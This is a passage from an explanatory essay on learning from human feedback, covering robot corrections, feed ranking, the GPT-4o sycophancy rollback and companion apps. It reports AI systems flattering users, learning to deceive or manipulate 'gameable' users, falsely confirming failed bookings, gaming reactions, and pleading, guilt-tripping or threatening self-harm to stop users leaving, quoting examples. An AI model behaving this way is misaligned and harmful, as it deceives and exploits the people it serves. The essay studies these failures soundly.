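Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in the push, which is seven for a seven-jointed arm. If the squared size of the actual push is 5 and the smallest possible squared size is 4.5, $\hat\beta$ is 7, and the known features explain the push well. If the smallest possible is 0.5, $\hat\beta$ is only about 0.8.

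To find out which values to expect, Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to correct a particular feature, such as the cup's angle or its distance from their body. They then calculated $\hat\beta$ with that feature in the robot's model and with it left out. It was significantly higher when the robot had the feature. From these data the robot can work out $p$, roughly the probability that its features explain a new push, and shrink the update accordingly:

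$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\,p\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

Bobu and colleagues treat features as quantities to minimize, so their version has a minus sign where this one has a plus. With $p$ at 0.1, the push in the earlier example would raise the table's weight from 0 to 0.02 instead of 0.2.

Twelve people then tried the method on four tasks. In two tasks, the robot had no feature for what people were asked to correct, and the cautious rule kept it significantly closer to the behavior they wanted. In the other two, the robot had the relevant feature, and the cautious rule performed as well as the ordinary one. People noticed less unwanted learning, but they didn't feel the robot understood the task any better. That makes sense, because ignoring a correction doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

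The method fails when the wrong feature happens to explain what the person did. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked people to guide the arm so that the coffee stayed away from their bodies. The robot had features for the table and a laptop but not for people. Some of the paths also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence from one of these that the laptop was what mattered. It had low confidence in every explanation for the paths that took the coffee past the laptop.

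More varied examples help, but a person at home may not want to provide a dozen. Bobu and colleagues suggest that robots also need ways to tell people what they have learned. Someone who heard the robot say "I'll stay away from the laptop" could correct the mistake at once.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) try to get more information from each correction. They note that dragging an arm away from a laptop also takes it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these effects could be the reason for the push. They propose that the robot repeat the same motion while the person rearranges the objects in a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, then only the laptop's position can explain why the motion became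 acceptable.

They tested this with a cup next to the laptop. None of their models could learn from corrections to the arm that only the laptop mattered. When the researchers gave examples by moving the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid, while two others avoided too much of the table. The researchers made all the examples themselves, so we don't yet know how ordinary users would rearrange a scene.

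The timing of people's corrections is another source of information. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from 120 people who had watched a robot arm put blocks into matching holes and could correct it at any time. The researchers had told them that the robot was learning and that its successes would earn them a bonus. In fact it followed fixed paths, and everyone got the full bonus.

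Wang and colleagues could predict these interventions better from seven features of the arm's motion than from path efficiency alone, the measure that earlier models would use here. It also mattered whether the arm was heading where people expected and how it had moved earlier. The timing of an intervention, combined with where people first grabbed the arm and which way they pulled, helped identify the right hole before they had finished the correction. This advantage disappeared when the data included corrections made at the very end of the motion. Timing also didn't help once people had let go, because they usually let go close to the hole.

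A robot that took every correction as proof of a mistake would learn the wrong lesson from corrections it didn't need. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), the study that collected these data, found that people tended to step in earlier when the robot seemed more competent, and sometimes corrected it when they didn't need to. Wang and colleagues had expected that people would trust a competent robot and might leave it alone until it was too late to correct a failure.

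One response is to assume less about what a correction means. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 of the corrections and assumed that the person's path was better than what the robot was about to do, not that it was ideal. It also assumed that the person thought the robot's behavior was getting steadily worse just before they stepped in. Comparisons from after the intervention were especially good for inferring the goal, while those from before it were better for predicting when someone would intervene, with an average error of about a second. Both worked about as well for people whose corrections the model had not been trained on. Nobody has yet tested whether a robot that uses these estimates needs fewer corrections.

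*OHP-RL* (2026) takes a similar approach to training robots. It uses human interventions to guide learning but doesn't treat them as demonstrations to copy, so the robot can find a better solution than the one the person improvised.

Software assistants have an advantage over robot arms, because people can tell them what they want changed. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests six language models on long web tasks by interrupting them, usually 60% of the way through. The simulated user adds to the request, revises it or takes part of it back. The agent has to work out which of its earlier steps still serve the new request, but it doesn't have to infer a hidden weight. The test is easier than real use in one respect, because every interruption is a real change to the task. Real users would also send messages by mistake or out of impatience, and an assistant would have to decide whether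 the goal had changed at all.

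## Feeds and chatbots trained on clicks, reactions and ratings

When someone pushes a robot arm, they usually want it to move. Clicks, angry faces and thumbs-ups are harder to interpret, but social media feeds and chatbots learn from them on a huge scale. Developers have to decide which of these signals count as success. A system will produce more of what people object to if its developers treat objections as interest. If they treat a lack of objections as success, the system may learn to keep people from objecting, whether or not it serves them better.

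### Facebook's angry reaction

Facebook gives each post a score and shows people the highest-scoring posts first. From about 2017, its engineers counted an emoji reaction such as "angry," "love," "sad" or "wow" as five likes. Choosing an emoji takes one more step than clicking "like," so they took this as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. Nieman Lab (2021) describes their reasoning, drawing on a *Washington Post* investigation of documents from whistleblower Frances Haugen.

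But a post can also make a strong impression by angering people. Suppose a like is worth one point and an angry reaction is worth five. If 100 people like a photo of a lost dog back at home and 30 people react angrily to a false story about a vaccine, the photo earns 100 points and the false story earns 150, if nothing else affects the score.

One employee asked whether the new weights would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news. The company could demote a bad post by halving its score, but a few posts scored as high as a billion and could still reach the top of the feed with half that.

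Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticizes the *Post* for emphasizing anger, since the engineers had given all the new reactions the same weight. This fairly defends the engineers' motives, but giving love and anger the same weight was the mistake, because the score then could not register an objection.

In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to that of four likes, and later to zero, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that users said in surveys they disliked seeing the angry face on their own posts. After the weight went to zero, the company's data scientists found that people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before.

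Zero may still not be the right weight. An angry reader may think that a post is false, that its author is hateful, or that the author is right and the news is terrible. A weight of zero discards all of these messages, while a negative weight would bury honest reports of injustice. Facebook would have to ask readers which of these they meant.

### Watching more than one wants to

Many feeds rely more on how long people watch than on their reactions. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take them away.

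Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. In their model, each user has an impulsive self that goes straight on to the next video whenever the current one grips it. Each user also has a reflective self that compares the videos with other ways to spend the time, but it gets to decide only when the impulsive self isn't gripped. They treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

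Let $\bar v$ be the average value of a video to the reflective self, and $W$ the value of spending that time elsewhere. After each video, the reflective self still wants more with probability $q$, and the impulsive self carries on regardless with probability $p$. The average number of videos in a session is then

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the user's average net benefit is

$$S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

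In both formulas, the first part covers the videos the user is glad to watch. The second covers those they watch after they have had enough, each of which gives them nothing and lowers their benefit by $W$. If the benefit would be negative, the user doesn't open the app.

Suppose an average video is worth 1.6 to the user and the time it takes is worth 1.

| The feed | $p$ | $q$ | Videos per session | Benefit to the user |
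|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Slightly harder than that | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 4.8 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of eight videos, so a platform that sees only session length can't tell them apart, even though one gives the user no net benefit and the other gives them more than the original did. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how hard its videos are to stop watching, the setting that maximizes viewing leaves the user with no net benefit.

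In this model, the platform also gets no early warning. Sessions keep getting longer until the user abruptly quits, so the platform's records look best just before the user leaves. A designer who saw only those records would probably blame something else for the departure.

Videos that are hard to stop watching aren't always bad. In another of the paper's examples, the more gripping videos are also more worthwhile, so the user benefits from more of them up to a point. The model also assumes that people can predict whether a visit will be good for them. Someone who keeps overestimating this would never quit, even though the visits left them worse off. People can also dispute the choice to side with the reflective self, since a man who thinks he ought to be watching lectures may be happy watching football.

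### Buttons for rejecting a video

A platform can learn more if it lets people reject what they don't want. YouTube has several buttons for this, and the Mozilla Foundation's 2022 study *Does this button work?* tested them. Its 22,722 volunteers used a tool that recorded which videos they rejected and what YouTube recommended afterward, over 567 million videos in all. The study randomly assigned people to different buttons and, as 9to5Google explains, included a control group whose rejections never reached YouTube.

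Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations resembled the videos people had rejected. Compared with sending no feedback, each control prevented this share of unwanted recommendations:

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The button whose name most clearly expresses refusal had the smallest effect, at 11%. DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective* reports that 39.3% of people in Mozilla's survey felt that the controls had no effect on their recommendations. On average the controls did have some effect, but an effect of 11% would be hard for anyone to notice.

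YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This is partly convincing, since someone who rejects one video about the economy may still want similar ones. But it doesn't explain everything Mozilla recorded. One user removed from their history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch. Within a week, YouTube recommended videos about a father who ate silica gel and a student who ate antacids. Within two months, it had recommended the grandmother video again.

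A user who clicks "Not interested" on a YouTube video clearly doesn't want that video, but may or may not want similar ones. YouTube could ask whether the user means the video, the channel or the subject.

More recent evidence from TikTok is more favorable to the buttons. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created automated accounts and gave each an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching only those on the topic. Betting soon made up 44.5% of the feed for an account that watched it, compared with 1.5% for one that skipped everything. The team then copied the viewing histories into new accounts to compare different ways of refusing content from the same starting point.

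In an initial test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not Interested." The accounts that used the button watched each video before rejecting it, so the explicit refusal outweighed the viewing. In ten of fifteen runs across all three topics, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. The other five runs showed no significant difference.

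Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts stop refusing the topic and start watching it again. They counted the topic as back if these accounts saw significantly more of it than accounts that kept refusing. It came back in eleven of the fifteen runs where accounts had refused by skipping, and in five of the fifteen where they had used "Not Interested."

Whether that is a fault depends on why a person started watching again. Someone who has rediscovered cooking wants the recipes back, but someone trying to give up gambling may have pressed the button in a clear moment and watched a betting video in a weak one. In the two-selves model, the gambler's reflective self rejected the topic and the impulsive self brought it back. TikTok could ask before restoring a topic that a user has repeatedly rejected, especially one like betting.

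The automated accounts were more consistent than people are. They followed nobody, liked nothing and rejected every video on their topic. Real users may not find the button, which is in the "Share" menu or appears after a long press, so Kaplan and colleagues don't dispute the many users who say the button doesn't work for them.

### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

A chatbot can also learn from what its users like, and OpenAI gave users' approval too much influence in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users complained the new version was obsequious. OpenAI said the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

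By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, blamed the episode on too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, was more specific. During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and likely to please users, and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

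A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can be enough to make training favor flattery. In an invented example, an honest reply earns 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply earns 0.6 and 0.9. When ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. Raising their share to 40% puts the flattering reply ahead, by 0.72 to 0.68.

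OpenAI's two accounts don't quite match. In April, it described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but in May it said the update had introduced a reward based on them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, noticed the discrepancy and said that "including thumbs up data at all is risky." OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That may be true, but a user can give a thumbs-up because a reply is good or because it agrees with them.

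Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares their responses with other users', and the group seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

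The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were close to what the model had just learned to improve. A model that had learned to win approval would be expected to pass. The testers' unease was the only objection independent of these measures, and OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to it.

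OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to try some updates on volunteers first. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This last change should help with people who enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later, but not with those who never tire of it.

This explanation comes from the company, which called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it isn't clear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

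### Learning which users to mislead

An earlier experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of ratings by making them the only goal. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on conversations with simulated users. A second language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. The team labeled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, then applied a form of preference optimization that needs only these two labels. They repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

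In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people with problems such as drinking, gambling or theft. The simulated users rewarded it for supporting what they wanted to do, and it began doing so within a few rounds. One user was a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards who was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called her plan "a clever one" and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

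Most people in therapy presumably wouldn't reward that, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users "gameable," meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Their profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice.

This happens because, if each user's rating counts in training, the model scores best by giving each kind of user what that kind rewards. The model could tell them apart without the word "gullible". In a version where half the users were gameable and the only other difference between the two groups was their favorite color, it learned to encourage the harmful plans of people who liked red but not of those who liked blue. When the users' opening messages and profiles were identical, it had to tell the groups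 apart during the conversation and made more mistakes, giving harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The team tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behavior but raised the model's scores on public tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on sycophancy and toxicity.

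They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter solved the problem. In therapy conversations, the model still learned to be harmful from borderline replies that the filter let through.

In a setting where the chatbot booked tickets, the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users who were told about the failure tended to give low ratings, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. With the filter in place, it stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This happened even though Williams and colleagues had told the filter that hiding errors from users counted as deception.

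The booking chatbot shows the difference between learning from a complaint and learning to prevent complaints. A developer who reads that a customer has no ticket can discover that the tool is broken and repair it. The training process could only change what the model told people, and because a false confirmation pleased them as much as a real one, ratings went up even though nobody got a ticket.

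These results show that the behavior can occur, but they don't measure how often it does. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. A booking tool that never works is also unrealistic. But the same behavior emerged in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and the 2% result means the problem can arise even when few of a company's users reward bad advice.

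*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a milder case, a chatbot trained to attract more "love" reactions. Users tended to send these as they finished a conversation, so the chatbot learned to finish conversations. The share of its messages that contained "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it even said "Bye!" in reply to gibberish. The reactions were sincere, but the chatbot reproduced the circumstances in which people gave them rather than whatever had earned them. One proposed fix is to reward these reactions only when a separate measure rates the reply as helpful.

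### Rephrasing, copying and edits

Asking people to rate replies interrupts them, so developers also look for feedback in what users do anyway. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two large collections of real chatbot conversations for messages in which users rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake, supplied a correction, asked for missing information or praised the reply. In a sample from one collection, 85 of the 86 messages that users sent from the fifth turn onward contained such feedback, most of it negative.

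Chatbots therefore have plenty of feedback to learn from, but it is hard to interpret. If a user looks at a chart and writes, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", the chatbot may have done a poor job, or the user may have thought of the label only after seeing the chart. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

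Praise was a particularly poor guide. In the collection from people who had come to compare chatbots, many of the praised replies followed jailbreaking attempts, in which users try to get a model to do something its safety training is supposed to prevent. Users were praising the model for complying, so a developer who trained on that praise would reward the failures that safety training is meant to remove.

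Liu and colleagues tried two ways of learning from these conversations. One used only whether the feedback was good or bad, making praised replies more likely and criticized ones less likely. When they used this method to train a small model, Vicuna-7B, on data from the chatbot comparisons, its score did not improve on a test of short questions and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a test of longer, harder ones.

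In the other approach, GPT-4o-mini used what people had said to rewrite each reply they criticized, and Vicuna learned from the rewrites. For comparison, another copy of Vicuna learned from new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the complaints. With data from everyday conversations, the copy that learned from the rewrites scored higher on the short questions, 6.86 out of 10 against 6.38. But on the harder test it scored 23.4 against 28.0, which was worse than Vicuna did without this extra training.

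Liu and colleagues suggest that the requests in the harder test already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. A complaint is about what one person found missing from one reply, and the next person may not want the same thing. It is often safest to fix that reply, and to change the model only when many people make the same complaint about the same kind of request.

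Developers can also record whether a user copies an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copy as depending on both whether the user liked the answer and whether they bothered to act on it. Someone who asks for a cover letter copies it, but someone who asks for the capital of Mongolia reads the answer and leaves. If a developer counted every uncopied answer as a failure, training would penalize good short answers.

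An edit contains more information, because it shows what the user wanted instead. A developer can train a model to imitate the edited text, to prefer it to the original, or to write drafts that need fewer changes. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) finds that no single method is always best, and that combining methods worked best on the two kinds of task it tested. Edits can still mislead, because a user who fixes one sentence may approve of the rest or may have run out of time.

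### Users who thank a system for failing

Someone who gives up on an assistant may not complain. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a system learns from such users. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day for a simulated user, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp ran this experiment 127 times with different judges, each run lasting between two weeks and a year.

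When the model judged its own work, it improved for a while and then got worse. Kongsilp also built a separate model to judge each attempt from the user's reaction. An early version classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. A later version was trained on a wider range of reactions, but on shopping tasks it still counted users politely giving up as a success. Three of its five runs collapsed after the assistant trained on those failures on the first night. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, the more failures there were among the assistant's training examples, the worse it ended up (correlation −0.81).

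The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and didn't train on the attempt if they hadn't. This kept failures out of the training, and for two weeks four of its five runs did nearly as well as runs that trained on the true outcomes. But clear verdicts were scarce, so the assistant had too little to learn from, and by day 60 it was doing no better than when it judged itself.

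Kongsilp then moved the system to customer service tasks, where customers saw only the conversation and couldn't tell whether the assistant had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which customers had sincerely thanked the assistant. Reading the reactions more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the missing information was in the company's database. Before a developer trains an assistant on a customer's thanks for a refund, someone should check that the customer got the refund.

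## Companion apps that answer a goodbye

"I'm going to head off now" is harder to misread than a click or a word of thanks. The user wants to stop talking, at least for today. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond to such goodbyes. These apps, which include Replika and Character.AI, offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or confidants. Most sell subscriptions or extras and some carry advertising, so they generally earn more from people who stay longer.

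People close most apps without saying goodbye, so De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether they say it to chatbots. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being app. The third set came from an earlier experiment in which people talked to a companion for fifteen minutes a day, and 11.8% of those conversations contained one. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a goodbye, and among some of the longest, more than half did.

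A company can use a short list of phrases to detect when a user, often an especially engaged one, is about to leave. People watching a video feed give no such notice. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas calls the goodbye "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app", and says that a company that makes money from engagement will be tempted to use it.

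### Six ways to delay a user

To see whether companies use it, De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye 200 times to each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's next reply. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
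|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Restraint | The chatbot grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13% |
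| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had said nothing about leaving | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. PolyBuzz used at least one in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none.

The abstract of the paper's first version gave the overall share of manipulative replies as 43%, and the latest abstract gives 37%. The app-by-app counts match the later figure, with 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000, or 37.4%, excluding Flourish. Including Flourish lowers the share to 31%. The phrase "nearly half" remains in the latest version's discussion, but the counts don't support it.

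*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, says that 21% of responses implied the user was neglecting the chatbot. The 21% is actually a share of the manipulative replies, which is about 8% of all the goodbyes to the five apps.

One can also question the label. "You're leaving already?" is what a friendly host says at the door, and the people who sorted the replies were two of the paper's authors. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, but that shows only that they applied their categories consistently. Better support comes from a later experiment, in which members of the public rated examples of five of the tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. (The researchers didn't test the sixth, ignoring the goodbye.)

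The audit doesn't show why the apps do this. On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and users write many of the characters on such platforms. A chatbot playing a jealous vampire that a user wrote may grab people's arms because the vampire would. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Replika offers a single companion designed by the company, and it used one of the tactics in almost a third of its replies.

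Joshi and colleagues point out that a language model can produce a manipulative reply that no designer intended, but add that the differences between platforms suggest design choices matter. Flourish supports this, since it shows that an app can let people leave. But it is only one app, and it also differs from the others in focusing on mental health and being run by a public benefit corporation. The other five apps' rates don't follow their business models neatly either. Chai carried ads and Replika didn't, yet Replika's rate was more than twice as high.

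### What people did after the goodbye

The audit recorded what the apps wrote but not whether it worked. De Freitas and colleagues therefore paid 1,161 people $3 each to talk for fifteen minutes to Jessie, a companion chatbot they had built on GPT-4. When the time was up, a message told participants to choose and send one of three farewells. It also said that once Jessie had replied, they could leave or keep chatting as long as they liked.

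The researchers randomly assigned each person one of six replies. The control group got "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day." The other five replies each used one of the tactics. The fear-of-missing-out reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." An "End Conversation" button then appeared, and people could stay for up to ten more minutes. The figures below are averages for the period after Jessie's reply.

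| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |

All five tactics significantly increased all three measures. The paper's claim that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×" applies only to the number of messages in the fear-of-missing-out group. Messages in that group rose by 3.37, a little over 14 times the control group's 0.23. Words rose by about six times the control figure and time by about five. The multiples are large mainly because people who got an ordinary goodbye hardly ever wrote again. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic gained about 80 seconds and three or four messages of five words each.

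Some of that gain may have nothing to do with emotion. The control reply ends the conversation, but a user who reads "I want to say one more thing" has to write back to hear it. A friendly question, such as whether the user has plans for the evening, might also have kept people chatting for a while. The experiment had no group that got such a question, so it can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of an ordinary invitation to answer.

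### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After leaving, participants rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through a change in something else, in this case a feeling.

Curiosity partly explained why the fear-of-missing-out tactic led to extra time, messages and words. Anger partly explained the extra messages and words under every tactic, but none of the extra time. That would fit people sending a short, irritated reply and then leaving, much as reactance theory would predict. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. When Jessie said that it existed solely for the user, curiosity worked against the tactic, perhaps because neediness puts people off.

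The absence of guilt may not carry over to real companions. Participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes, and people who have talked to a companion every night for a year may feel they owe it something. Participants also gave their ratings after deciding whether to stay, so some may have inferred from the fact that they stayed that they were curious.

Participants' messages are more revealing than their ratings of their feelings. The researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In 75.4% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% of participants were polite, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively; these categories could overlap.

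Everyone in the fear-of-missing-out group was curious, typically replying with something like "Sure what is it?" Attempts to restrain the user provoked the most hostility, including "Are you threatening me?" One participant answered a plea from the chatbot, Jessie, with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Others tried to let Jessie down gently. When Jessie told one of them that it feared being left alone again, the participant replied, "You have been more than enough." After Jessie grabbed another participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

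All of these messages counted as engagement. A company that tracked only messages and minutes would record "You can't stop me" as a success, just as Facebook's ranking once treated an angry face as a sign of interest. The company could avoid this by ending its count at the first goodbye, so that it would gain nothing from any of the tactics.

The polite replies also bear on a popular remedy, which is to remind users that they are talking to a machine. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports that most American state bills on chatbot safety would require companies to do this, often at regular intervals. Michal Luria, who co-wrote the Center for Democracy & Technology report, told Karpas that almost all users already know. The researchers had told the experiment's participants that they would be talking to an AI companion, and many still answered Jessie's pleas as they might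 have answered a person's.

### Shorter chats and the cost to the company

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the "one more thing" reply works better after a longer conversation, as it should if it depends on attachment. They had 1,160 people talk to the chatbot for either five or fifteen minutes, then gave them either a neutral farewell or that reply. The reply again kept people longer, and the length of the conversation made no difference.

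On a 100-point scale, the reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. This supports the view that enjoyment wasn't what made people stay. But ten extra minutes is too short to form a relationship, so the result shows that fear of missing out works on near strangers, not how tactics such as emotional neglect work on people who are attached.

The next experiment tested how the tactics might harm a company. It was partly a response to complaints on Reddit, where participants in the earlier experiment called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive" and compared it to former partners. This time 1,137 people imagined using a companion app, read a user's goodbye and the app's reply, and rated both the reply and the company.

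After a neutral reply, people rated their intention to quit the app at 46 out of 100. The rating rose to 74 after restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to answer. The same three tactics made people more inclined to warn others about the app. Restraint and emotional neglect also led more people to think the company should be liable or deserved to be sued. The liability ratings deserve less weight, since people gave the company 58 out of 100 even when the chatbot had said only "Okay. That's all for now".

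Teasers that played on fear of missing out kept people longest, but they had no significant effect on any of these ratings, and people held them against the company less than any other tactic. Companies that dropped whatever drove customers away might therefore stop the pleading and arm-grabbing but keep the teasers.

People can notice this kind of manipulation to some extent, though De Freitas told Karpas they aren't very good at it. In the last experiment, people rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but not as something to punish. Noticing may also help. According to the abstract of a later talk by De Freitas, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity.

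### Leaving a real companion

The participants who talked to Jessie said goodbye because the researchers told them to. They had no pressing reason to leave, and some may have thought that staying would help the study. The researchers paid a bonus for extra minutes but didn't announce it beforehand, so it shouldn't have influenced anyone. These conditions were the same in every group, so they can't explain why some replies kept people longer than others, but they could easily have made the effects larger or smaller than they would be in ordinary use.

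Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, provide evidence from people who really wanted to leave. They interviewed sixteen young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and thirteen shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support. She said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". Another participant tried to give up the app Kindroid but went back because its animated characters seemed so alive.

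The worst case involved a character that another user had based on someone with a mental illness in a book. The participant hadn't read the book. The character told her to change out of a dress before a party, and when she wanted to break up, it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She was too frightened to try another AI relationship.

A companion app has to work out whether a goodbye belongs to the story or to the user. Some people enjoy stories about jealous lovers, in which "I'm leaving you" may be just another line, and the chatbot's reply could be defended as staying in character. The app could ask once, out of character, and accept the answer. "I think I'll log off now" is not ambiguous in this way, because logging off is seldom part of the story.

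Resistance also failed outside of goodbyes. One woman told her companion that she disliked how it kept turning their conversations toward sex. They argued about it, she said, "but he couldn't change". Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships in ways that benefit the product and harm the user.

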